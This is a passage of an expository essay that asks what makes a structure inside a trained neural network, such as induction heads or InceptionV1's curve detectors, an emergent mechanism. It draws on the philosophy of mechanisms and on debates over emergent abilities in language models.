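# What counts as an emergent mechanism inside a trained neural network

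## What researchers find inside trained networks

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple arithmetic steps. Programmers write the steps, but a training procedure sets most of the numbers the steps use, often billions of them. The trained network can translate a sentence or recognise a dog, although nobody wrote rules for either. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computation inside such networks to work out how they produce their outputs. They have reported parts of language models that copy text, neurons that respond to curves, and, in networks that generate pictures, groups of units that draw trees. They disagree about when such a structure is a mechanism of the network and when it is a product of how researchers looked for it.

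### The parts of a network

Training adjusts a network's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed while the network is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, and these change with every input. The network computes them in stages, called layers, each of which takes in activations from earlier ones. In the simplest kind of layer, a neuron multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero, so a neuron either stays at zero or "fires" with some positive strength.

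A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score as the possible next one. Most current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the transformer in a way that makes its parts easier to study separately, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still use that description. Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a vector representing the token at that position. Every layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. If h stands for the vectors at all positions, then one transformer layer, leaving aside a rescaling step, computes

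h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

By the last layer, the stream is the sum of the original token vectors and everything the layers have added. The network converts that sum into scores for the next token.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Attn is a set of attention heads, and only these move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three short vectors called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the match scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. It then multiplies the mixture by another set of weights and adds the result to the current position's stream. A head "attends" to a token when that token's proportion is large. One set of weights determines where a head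 attends and another determines what it copies from there, so researchers can study the two separately.

InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied in detail, is a convolutional network with no attention heads or residual stream. Each neuron takes input from a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies that neuron with the same weights at every position in the image. Only later layers combine information from distant parts of the image, because their neurons cover more of it.

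An image generator works in the opposite direction from a classifier, turning random noise, often together with a written prompt, into pixels. Some generators do this in one pass, while diffusion models run the same network many times and remove a little noise at each pass. Their layers may be convolutional or transformer layers, as in classifiers. Switching off a unit in a generator may visibly remove the trees from a picture, whereas in a classifier it can only change the scores of some labels.

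### Training, seeds and checkpoints

Training starts from random weights. The network processes a batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how wrong its outputs were, and gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This cycle usually repeats many times. A language model's loss is low when the network gives a high probability to the token that comes next in the text. InceptionV1's loss was low when the network put an image in the right category. Neither formula includes a term for copying or for curves.

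The random starting point of a training run is called its seed. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce networks with different weights, and researchers have to check case by case how far the networks' internal structures agree. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one moment in training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) saved dozens of checkpoints for each of several designs, which let them identify when a structure appeared during training. The copying heads described below appeared abruptly.

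### Features, circuits and two tools

A feature is a neuron, a direction or some other pattern of activation that researchers take to stand for one property of the input, such as the presence of a curve. Definitions differ on what a pattern must do to count as a feature. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) count any interpretable property that neurons encode. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the pattern to predict the concept and causally affect how the network expresses it. The looser definition is the better starting point because the stricter one settles by definition what an experiment should test.

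Features need not line up with neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction that cuts across many neurons. The residual stream gives another reason to think in directions. In layers with a ReLU, single neurons are a natural unit because the ReLU acts on each one separately, but nothing singles out individual coordinates in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would not change the network's behavior.

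A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one task. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka require it to be the smallest such subset. Barez and colleagues treat a circuit as a way of describing a mechanism, which is the organisation in the network that produces the behaviour. The distinction matters because a circuit can describe the mechanism incorrectly.

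Researchers often look for features with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether the current word is a noun. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain enough information to recover that property. But the network may not use this information, which could be left over from earlier processing.

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of properties in advance. It is a second, auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. An encoder turns h into a list z, typically several times longer than h and mostly zeros. A decoder then adds up the dictionary directions in the amounts that z gives, to produce a reconstruction ĥ. In the standard version, training minimises

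‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second, the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then look at which inputs switch on a given entry and try to name what those inputs share. The dictionary's size and the value of λ, which sets how heavily the second term counts, are the researcher's choices.

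### A circuit that copies text

The best-known circuit in language models consists of two attention heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues found it in small two-layer transformers without MLPs, and illustrated it with the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, which repeats the name Dursley. Suppose the name is split into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". "Mr Dursley" has appeared once, and the text has now reached "Mr Durs". In the table, the first mention occupies positions 1 to 4, and the current token, "urs", is at position 43.

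| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | (nothing useful) |
| 2 | D | a trace of "Mr" |
| 3 | urs | a trace of "D" |
| 4 | ley | a trace of "urs" |
| … | … | … |
| 41 | Mr | a trace of whatever came before |
| 42 | D | a trace of "Mr" |
| 43 | urs | a trace of "D" |

In the first step, a previous-token head in layer one attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that earlier token into the current position's stream. The stream at position 4 now contains the identity of its own token, "ley", and some information about the token before it, "urs".

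An induction head in layer two performs the second step. At position 43, it computes its query from the current token, "urs". Its keys depend on the traces that the first head left. The trace at position 4 is "urs", so the key there matches the query, and the head attends from position 43 to position 4. It then copies the identity of the token at position 4, "ley", which raises the score of "ley" as the next token, and the network completes "Dursley".

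If the token at position j already occurred at an earlier position i, an induction head attends from j to i + 1 and raises the score of the token there. If the token at j has not occurred before, the head attends to the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

A single layer can't do this, because the key at "ley" would have to depend on "urs" before any head had brought that information over. The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues examined did copy, but more like a lookup table of likely combinations, which led to characteristic errors. For example, a head that raises the chance of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also has to raise the chance of "keep … in bay". The two-layer circuit contains a rule that holds for any tokens.

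Elhage and colleagues used that generality to test the account. They fed the model a string of random tokens, repeated three times, so that patterns of English could not help with prediction, and the heads attended as the account predicts. They also inspected the weights. If the account is right, the weights that match queries to keys should favour identical tokens, and the weights that copy should raise the score of the copied token. Both held for every induction head in the model, by a summary measure that they call imperfect. They raised the concern that this check was circular, since they had first noticed these heads because their keys depended unusually strongly on an earlier head. They answered that a strong dependence need not favour identical tokens, as it did here. That answer is reasonable, though it covers only one small model.

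For larger models, where reading the weights is much harder, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens and left their inner workings to be argued separately. Heads met that definition to varying degrees, with a clear group well above chance, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. Later work has also complicated the two-step account. Saanum (2025) found induction heads that also take into account what came before the matched token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes heads that copy one token at a time from heads that seem to copy a whole word, which in the example would mean copying "Dursley" all at once.

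### A neuron that responds to curves

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) studies a family of ten neurons in a middle layer of the vision network InceptionV1, focusing on one called 3b:379. This neuron responds most to curves of one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it, while the others respond most to other orientations. It fires in about 11% of cases across the image dataset, usually weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and the images that activated the neuron most strongly were ones he had labelled as curves. Weaker responses matched curves less closely. Weighted by their contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves account for 55%, which leaves 45% to be explained by labelling errors and noisy images. The group then tested the neuron on curves they had drawn. Some raised its activation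 to 24 standard deviations above average. Colour made little difference, but a barely visible change in orientation or curvature could alter the response sharply.

InceptionV1 was trained to label whole images correctly, and during that training it developed curve neurons, which it assembles from simpler detectors in earlier layers. The number of curve detectors researchers find depends on the method they use. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders, applied to the network's early layers, revealed further curve detectors outside the well-studied family of neurons. Those features may have been there all along, and researchers may have missed them by looking at single neurons. But a sparse autoencoder is itself trained, on an objective that favours short descriptions, and some of what it finds could come from that objective. Researchers also found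 the copying heads through a measurement, a score for how much one head's weights read from another's output, and a software bug put errors into the first published diagram of those scores.

Researchers who want to show that a structure is more than a product of their instruments tend to appeal to four kinds of evidence: changing the structure changes the output as their account predicts, the network divides there into parts with distinct functions, the structure appears abruptly during training, and it reappears in networks trained from other random seeds. Nobody designed the copying heads or the curve neurons, and analysts used tools to find them. Which of these kinds of evidence, if any, would show that they belong to the network?

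## What philosophers of science mean by a mechanism

Whether the copying heads are a mechanism depends partly on what the word means, and philosophers have argued about that for about thirty years. The new mechanists, a loose group who came to prominence in the 1990s, noticed that biologists usually explain an event by describing the parts that work together to produce it, and seldom by deriving it from a law of nature. Most of the group's examples come from cells and nervous systems, but their definitions are general enough to try applying to a neural network.

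### The definitions and what they share

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, to use one of their examples, the entities include the two cells, the transmitter molecules and the receptors, and the activities include releasing, diffusing and binding. They insist on activities because a thing causes change only by doing something, as penicillin does when it cures pneumonia.

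The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) collects several rival definitions. In 1996 Stuart Glennan required a mechanism's parts to interact according to "direct causal laws". Machamer and colleagues objected that biology has few such laws, and Glennan's 2002 version requires only generalisations about the parts that still hold when someone intervenes on them. In 2005 William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen described "a structure performing a function" through its parts, their operations and their organisation. In 2012 Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson identified a mechanism by the phenomenon it is responsible for, as does Glennan's later "minimal" definition, which many philosophers now use. Under that definition, a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it.

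The minimal definition omits some things that matter for networks. It doesn't mention function, so a mechanism may serve no purpose. It doesn't mention regularity either, because some philosophers wanted to allow for mechanisms that work only once. Nor does it say how a mechanism must come into being. A circuit that formed gradually and exists in only one network could therefore still be a mechanism. Abrupt appearance and recurrence across seeds could matter only as evidence, or because they bear on the word "emergent". The definition does require a causal role, since the parts must contribute to the phenomenon. James Woodward also wanted each part to be independently changeable, but the minimal definition drops that requirement and allows systems that divide less cleanly.

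All these accounts share four conditions: a phenomenon, parts, activities and organisation. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that mechanists have mostly declined to give necessary and sufficient conditions, so the four are better read as a summary of how scientists use the term than as a strict test. The copying circuit in the two-layer transformer meets all four.

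| Condition | Signalling between nerve cells | Copying in the two-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | An electrical signal in one cell leads to one in the next | When a token repeats, the score rises for the token that followed it last time |
| Parts | Two cells, transmitter molecules, receptors | A previous-token head, an induction head, and the stretches of the residual stream that they read and write |
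| Activities | Releasing, diffusing, binding | Attending one position back, leaving a trace, matching a query to a key, copying |
| Organisation | The cells lie close together, and release comes before binding | The previous-token head is in the earlier layer and writes what the induction head's keys depend on |

The phenomenon has to be specified first because every mechanism is a mechanism of something, and what belongs to it depends on what is relevant to that phenomenon. Nearly the whole network is relevant if the phenomenon is that the model predicts text well, but much less is relevant if it is that the model raises the score of the token that followed an earlier match, even among random tokens.

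Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from an aggregate, whose effect is just the sum of what its parts do separately. The distinction is easy to miss in a transformer because every head adds its output to the same stream. If two heads each raise the score of "ley" and neither uses the other's output, their combined effect is the sum of their separate effects. The copying circuit is not an aggregate, because neither of its heads would produce any copying without the other.

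### Correlation and fit

A correlation can be evidence of a mechanism, but it isn't one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, contrast mechanistic explanations with statistical ones, in which X explains Y whenever

P(Y | X) ≠ P(Y)

Ice-cream sales and temperature pass this test, and they add that ice-cream sales and shark attacks would too. A successful probe establishes only this kind of relation.

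A description can also predict a system's behaviour perfectly without identifying its mechanism. Philosophers call such a description a phenomenal model. It gives the inputs, the outputs and whatever alters the relation between them, but leaves out the causal structure inside. The Stanford entry's example is the claim that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a hallucinogenic virtue, which only redescribes what needed explaining. The rule "After a repeated token, predict whatever followed it before" is a phenomenal model of copying. A mechanistic model can leave out details, but some of its variables must correspond to components of the system, and the dependencies between those variables must correspond to causal relations between the components.

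By this standard, Olsson and colleagues' behavioural definition of induction heads only picks out candidate parts. The two-step story about traces and matching does offer a mechanism, but on its own it is what philosophers call a how-possibly account, a description of an arrangement that could produce the behaviour. Elhage and colleagues checked the weights of their small model and found evidence that it actually works that way.

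Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar distinction for networks. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the model's own. The second standard is harder to meet. It is also harder to apply, because an explanation in terms of "traces" and "matches" predicts no particular vectors until someone specifies which vectors count as a trace.

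In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study trained networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a capacity into sub-functions, finding the parts that carry them out, and where possible rebuilding the system from what they have learned. Their main example, which tests the distinction, is later work on the curve neurons of InceptionV1. Researchers traced the neurons' inputs back through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. They found detectors for simple oriented edges feeding into detectors for lines, which fed into detectors for curves. One of the researchers then set the weights of an empty network by hand to follow the same plan. The handmade curve detectors responded to the same images much as the trained ones did.

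Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed. That seems too strong if the only evidence is the matching responses, since a programmer could presumably build curve detectors with a different organisation whose responses would also match. The rebuild shows that the proposed organisation is sufficient for the behaviour. The evidence that InceptionV1 itself uses that organisation comes mainly from the connections the researchers traced in the trained weights.

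### Telling a part from a bystander

Many things happen inside a system while it produces a phenomenon, but only some of them contribute to it. When someone performs a mental task, for example, blood flow in the brain changes, and an MRI scanner detects the change. Carl Craver argued in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* that this change is not part of the mechanism for the task, because preventing it would not stop the person from performing the task. Philosophers use the term constitutive relevance for the relation between a phenomenon and the components that contribute to it.

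Craver's test for it is mutual manipulability, which Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, set out before criticising it. Suppose that X is inside a system S, that X does φ, and that S as a whole does ψ. The test consists of two conditionals:

- If someone intervenes to change X's φ-ing, then S's ψ-ing changes.
- If someone intervenes to change S's ψ-ing, then X's φ-ing changes.

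If both conditionals hold, X's φ-ing is a component of the mechanism. If neither X nor S can be manipulated through the other, X's φ-ing is irrelevant. Craver's fullest statement doesn't cover cases where only one conditional holds, although he discusses one such case himself, blood flow, which changes with the task but makes no difference to it.

For the induction head, φ is attending from the second "urs" to "ley" and copying what is there, and ψ is completing repeated text. To change the part, a researcher would stop the head from attending to "ley" and check whether the score of "ley" falls. To change the whole, the researcher would replace text that doesn't repeat with text that does, and check whether the head begins to attend in the predicted way. Elhage and colleagues changed the whole, using repeated random tokens. That experiment alone can't show that the head contributes to the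 completion, because a head might attend to the right token and write something that no later step uses. Their inspection of the copying weights makes this unlikely, but intervening on the head would test it directly.

Baumgartner, Casini and others object to the conditional that runs from the whole to the part. Craver required the interventions to be ideal in Woodward's sense, which means that an intervention on one thing may affect another only through the first. But what a whole does depends on what its parts do, so nobody can change the whole without also changing some of its parts directly. Such an intervention isn't ideal, so nothing can pass the test. That means nothing is a component of anything if passing is necessary for being a component, and the test can never identify a component if passing is merely sufficient.

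Baumgartner and Casini first proposed an alternative in 2017, the No De-Coupling theory, which is based on this difficulty. As the Stanford entry summarises it, a phenomenon and its constituents are unbreakably coupled, because whatever causes a change in the phenomenon also causes a change among the constituents. Researchers who can't separate the two infer that the parts make up the phenomenon, since that would explain the failure. This keeps constitution distinct from causation, as Craver had wanted. The theory is hard to apply in practice because "unbreakably" covers every possible intervention, and experimenters try only some of them.

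Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich replied to the critics in 2021 by redescribing the phenomenon. They treat it as a relation between an input and an output, and they say that a component is whatever lies causally between the two. Changing the input is then an ordinary intervention with ordinary effects further along. To establish that something is a component, they say, it is enough to show all of the following:

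- With the input present, blocking the part's activity alters or prevents the output.
- Stimulating the part's activity produces the output.
- When the input leads to the output in the normal way, the part's activity occurs too.
- The activity that the experimenter blocks or stimulates is of the same kind, and within the same range, as the activity that normally occurs.

Requiring a matching range is especially useful for networks, because a researcher can set an activation to any value, including values that no real input would produce.

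Baumgartner and Casini object that the new account turns constitution into ordinary causation. Their reason is that tapping a worm on the head changes the input to its locomotion, but changing the relation between input and movement would require rewiring its brain. They also object that the account offers no way to rule anything out as a component, because a real component can fail the tests. Craver and his co-authors themselves give the example of a person with two kidneys, who can lose one with no change in the regulation of the blood because the other compensates.

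The first complaint matters less for neural networks than in metaphysics, because a network has a definite input and output, and researchers who study copying want to know the causal path between them. The Stanford entry, which Craver co-wrote, now treats mutual manipulability as a test for relevance and causal betweenness as a theory of what relevance is. On that reading, a head is part of the mechanism because it lies on the causal path, and the results of interventions are evidence that it does.

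The complaint about ruling things out is more serious. If two heads can each do the copying, removing one may change nothing, but it would be wrong to call that head irrelevant, just as it would be wrong to call a kidney irrelevant because a person can live with one. Betweenness also includes too much. The step that turns the final stream into scores lies between every input and every output, so it would belong to the mechanism of everything the model does. Describing the phenomenon more precisely helps. If we ask why "ley" scores higher after a repetition than it would have otherwise, the conversion step can stay in the background, since it works the same way in both cases.

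### Does a network do anything?

Machamer and colleagues require a mechanism to include activities, and according to the Stanford entry, relations of mathematical necessity are not mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe neural networks as mathematical objects, deterministic functions from inputs to outputs. If a network is a function, it doesn't do anything, and its heads "attend" and "copy" only figuratively.

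Rabiza responds to this objection in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). He maps the philosophers' terms onto an image classifier: neurons and filters are entities, filtering and pooling are activities, the stored weights and an incoming image form the starting condition, and the scores for the labels are the finishing condition. He concedes that this description is not a complete mechanistic explanation because it leaves out the hardware. His first defence is that it can still be a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately omits physical detail but limits what any machine running the network must be like. His second is that philosophers already speak of mechanisms in systems defined purely mathematically. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, has a tape and a device that reads and writes on it, and their organised activities explain what it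 computes even if nobody has built one.

A more direct answer is that the objection applies only to the mathematical function a network computes, not to the running network. A function only pairs inputs with outputs, and two networks can produce the same pairing by different steps. Over a limited set of texts, one could copy by matching tokens and another by looking up the answers in a table. Copying by matching is therefore a property of a computation, and a computation that runs on a physical machine takes time and has causes and effects. If someone overwrites a stored value halfway through, later values change.

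Attention heads are awkward to treat as parts because they have no fixed place on a chip. The same circuitry may compute one head and then another, and a large model may spread its work over many chips. The new mechanists can accept this, since they allow for components with no tidy location. They also expect explanations in each field to stop at a level the field treats as unproblematic. Neurobiologists often stop at molecules, so interpretability researchers can reasonably stop at multiplications.

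Rabiza's list of activities needs one correction because it includes back-propagation, the procedure that works out how each weight should change during training. The Stanford entry separates explanations that give a phenomenon's causal history from those that describe the structure underlying it. Back-propagation is part of the copying circuit's causal history, but it does not run when the finished model completes "Dursley".

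### Would any set of weights pass?

Critics of the new mechanists have long complained that the definition is so permissive that it is trivial. *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016), for example, calls for more constraints. *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein's review of these disputes, gives the example of a flowing liquid. Its molecules interact to produce the flow, yet any of them could change places without affecting the result. If that counts as a mechanism, it is hard to see what the definition would exclude.

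As Craver puts it, a good mechanistic explanation includes all and only the relevant components. A thousand weights picked at random from the two-layer transformer would therefore not count as the mechanism for copying. Some of them probably matter, and deleting them all would probably make copying worse, but the set includes weights that are irrelevant to copying and leaves out most of the relevant ones.

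The whole network is harder to rule out as a mechanism. It certainly produces the copying, and it has plenty of organisation. It fails only the requirement that a mechanism contain no irrelevant parts, so ruling it out requires a usable test of irrelevance, which the 2021 account doesn't supply. A critic can also choose the phenomenon to suit the set of parts. For example, any thousand weights are trivially responsible for the phenomenon "whatever difference these weights make to the output".

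The definition allows such phenomena. Researchers exclude them by stating what they want to explain before they look for the parts, and by choosing a phenomenon they can recognise without mentioning the parts. Copying repeated tokens qualifies because anyone can observe it from outside the model. The charge of triviality is partly right, since calling a set of weights "a mechanism" without saying what it is a mechanism for tells us very little. But a claim about a named phenomenon over a stated range of inputs can be false, as the claim about the random thousand is.

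### In the world or in the question?

If a mechanism depends this much on which phenomenon is chosen, it might seem to depend on the researcher. Philosophers divide roughly into two camps on this question. Craver defends the ontic view, on which mechanisms are causal structures in the world and a description is good insofar as it gets the relevant ones right. Bechtel replies that "mechanisms do not explain themselves" and that an explanation is something a person gives in answer to a question. Hochstein thinks much of the disagreement is about terminology. Once the mechanism, the model that represents it and the explanation that uses the model have separate names, both sides can agree that the mechanism is in the world and the explanation depends on an audience.

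The same division appears in writing on neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include the ontic view in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which requires explanations to meet four conditions. Explanations must be model-level, meaning they concern the network itself and not the software around it that samples text or calls other tools; ontic, meaning they refer to things really present in the network; causal-mechanistic, meaning they trace a continuous chain from input to output; and falsifiable. The definition assumes that a trained network contains a structure for explanations to match, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a single ideal explanation of this kind. But they accept that the best explanation for a given person depends on the concepts that person has and the precision the task requires.

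Kästner and Crook consider the researcher's interests at an earlier stage. They look for "epistemically relevant elements" in a network, robust patterns that sustain its behaviour and also bear on what some agent wants to know. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Whether it does is a question to discuss with the evidence on how networks divide.

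These positions are closer than they sound. A researcher chooses the phenomenon, the range of inputs and the level of detail, and different choices can pick out different parts. Those choices don't determine what happens when someone blocks a head. If one researcher asks how a model copies random tokens and another asks how it completes familiar surnames, they may correctly describe two different circuits. But if the first says that a certain head copies random tokens, and no later step uses what that head writes, the claim is false regardless of what the researcher wanted to know.

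## What "emergent" adds to "mechanism"

The minimal definition of a mechanism doesn't specify how it arose, so a circuit that an engineer wires by hand can qualify as easily as one that training produces. The word "emergent" should add something to this definition, but writers on neural networks use it in at least four senses, one of which adds nothing.

### Learned and not designed

In its loosest sense, "emergent" describes anything a network acquires in training without anyone building it in. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that some writers apply the word to every capability that develops implicitly while a model learns to predict the next token. This use depends only on where a structure came from, not on what kind of structure it is. It therefore covers the copying heads and the curve neurons, but also every weight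 in a trained network, including weights that do nothing useful.

### Absent in small models, present in large ones

The most common use of "emergent" in writing on language models comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, on a test of short sums and multiplications, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Scores for LaMDA, another model family, rose at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues did not treat these thresholds as fixed, since better training data could lower them.

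Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric can create the jump. Suppose a correct answer has five tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵, while the expected number of wrong tokens is 5(1 − p).

| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of a fully correct answer | Expected wrong tokens |
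|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next. The last column falls steadily, but the middle one stays near zero and then rises sharply. Berti and colleagues recount that Schaeffer's group rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a metric that gives partial credit and reported smooth improvement. The group also produced artificial jumps in vision networks, which suggests that an experimenter can create the appearance of emergence.

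Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six tasks, they found that the probability assigned to the right answers rose with model size even among small models that scored near chance. But they also pointed to jumps on classification tasks, where answers are too short for errors to compound.

Later work has not settled the matter, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness as contested. Berti and colleagues doubt that partial credit measures arithmetic skill, since an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 may have only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues applied two continuous metrics to multiple-choice exams and still saw scores improve only once the training loss had fallen below a threshold. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025),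 Zhao and colleagues trained at least 200 small transformers at each of several sizes. Even on a continuous metric, the runs fell into a successful cluster and a failing one, while the chance of success rose smoothly with size. Training one network per size could therefore produce a jump that an average over many runs would hide. However, Berti and colleagues also describe a study of several thousand public models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

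Schaeffer's group seem right that scoring produces some of the jumps, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it produces all of them. The dispute matters less to the question of mechanisms than it might seem, because both sides are arguing about curves that compare the outputs of different networks. Such curves can't show how the parts of any one network are organised.

### More than a sum of parts

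A third sense concerns the relation between a whole and its parts. In *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt (2006) sets out four conditions that a property of a whole must meet to be a mere aggregate of its parts' properties, and he counts a property as emergent if it fails any of them. In one of his examples, an inductor, a capacitor and a resistor form an electronic oscillator when connected in the right way to a voltage source, though none of them oscillates alone. Engineers can calculate the oscillator's frequency from its parts, so a property that is emergent in this sense can still be completely explained.

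Wimsatt illustrates the conditions with a chain of idealised amplifiers, whose total amplification is the product of their individual amplifications. The table also includes the copying circuit, in a model that contains only the circuit's two heads.

| Condition for an aggregate | Amplifiers in a chain | Copying circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for equivalent ones, changes nothing | Holds: the order of multiplication doesn't matter | Fails: with the induction head in the first layer, there are no traces for it to match |
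| Adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property | Holds: another amplifier changes only the total | Fails: without the previous-token head, copying disappears |
| Splitting the system up and recombining the pieces changes nothing | Holds: (A₁A₂)(A₃A₄) equals A₁A₂A₃A₄ | Fails: two one-head networks do not copy, even if someone adds their outputs together |
| The parts do not help or hinder one another | Holds on a logarithmic scale such as decibels | Fails: the induction head depends on what the previous-token head wrote |

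The circuit passes some versions of these tests. Swapping two heads in the same layer has no effect, because they read the same stream and the layer adds their outputs. Adding a second induction head might only make the copying stronger. Wimsatt finds something similar in amplifiers connected partly in series and partly in parallel, where only certain groups of them can be swapped. He values the conditions mainly because the way a system fails them reveals how it is organised.

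The conditions are less useful for deciding which mechanisms are emergent. A mechanism differs from an aggregate in being organised, so every mechanism is emergent in this sense. Wimsatt says that explaining a phenomenon by a lower-level mechanism most often shows it to be emergent. True aggregates are also rare. Mass is the only one he recognises among the examples he tabulates. His amplifiers meet the conditions only as an idealisation, because real amplifiers distort strong signals and their order then matters. A transformer with random weights would also fail the conditions.

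### A simpler description that still predicts

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) takes its sense of "emergent" from the study of complex systems. Emergence in this sense requires at least a coarse-graining, a description that groups many detailed states together. This description must be shorter than the detailed one and still predict what the system will do. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts the flow of water from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without tracking individual molecules.

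Coarse variables of this kind "screen off" the details, meaning that someone who knows the coarse variables gains nothing for prediction by learning the rest. If C is the coarse description, D the details and Y the outcome, then

P(Y | C, D) = P(Y | C)

For the copying circuit, C would specify which token each trace identifies and where the induction head attends. That is enough to predict which token's score the circuit raises, but not by how much, which depends on the weights. C therefore screens off the details only for the question of which token's score rises. The variables in C also have to describe the inside of the network, so a phenomenal model such as "predict whatever followed last time" doesn't qualify.

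Krakauer and colleagues say that the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

- Scaling: adding more components of the same general kind leads to a new organisation, which a simpler description fits.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation fits a new description.
- Compression: the system itself uses compressed internal representations.
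- Novel bases: the system forms a new set of elements, a kind of internal alphabet, in which it encodes regularities.
- Generalisation: what the system acquires on one task also serves for different tasks.

Only criticality involves suddenness, and they say explicitly that emergence does not require it. Suddenness is not sufficient either. A program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last control loop, then suddenly perform much better, even though nothing emergent has happened. This seems right, so a sudden change within one training run can't establish emergence by itself.

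Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many similar components follow simple rules and produce something complex, as molecules do in a fluid. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes in structure from a complex environment, as organisms, economies and language models do. The second kind needs stronger evidence, because a language model's impressive answer may only show that its enormous training text contained something similar. They therefore want evidence of coarse variables inside the network as well as good performance. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and note that most of the 137 abilities listed by Wei's group remain untested against it.

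One objection is that coarse descriptions are easy to produce. "The network outputs something" is very short and never wrong. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, respond by making every claim of emergence relative to a stated coarse-graining and a stated property that it must improve. They show that coarseness alone isn't enough by reducing each of two 450-node networks to nine communities. Three measures of cohesion rise in one network and fall in the other. They accept that the choice of description depends on the observer, but once the coarse-graining and the property are fixed, whether the claim holds does not. Researchers already have to name a phenomenon before looking for its mechanism. To call that mechanism emergent, they must also check that the coarse description predicts the phenomenon.

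Philosophers often discuss a different notion, weak emergence. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale state weakly emergent if it follows from a system's small-scale rules and external conditions but can be derived only by simulation. Baker, in *Emergence and Simulation*, illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule. For some patterns, the only way to find out what happens is to run the grid. The definition fits training fairly well, since researchers usually have to train a network to learn which circuits will form. It fits the finished copying circuit badly, because Elhage and colleagues could work out much of what it does by reading the weights. Successfully explaining a circuit can therefore count against calling it weakly emergent. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that the large-scale states must also be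 compressible, which brings the notion closer to that of Krakauer and colleagues.

### Can training aim at something emergent?

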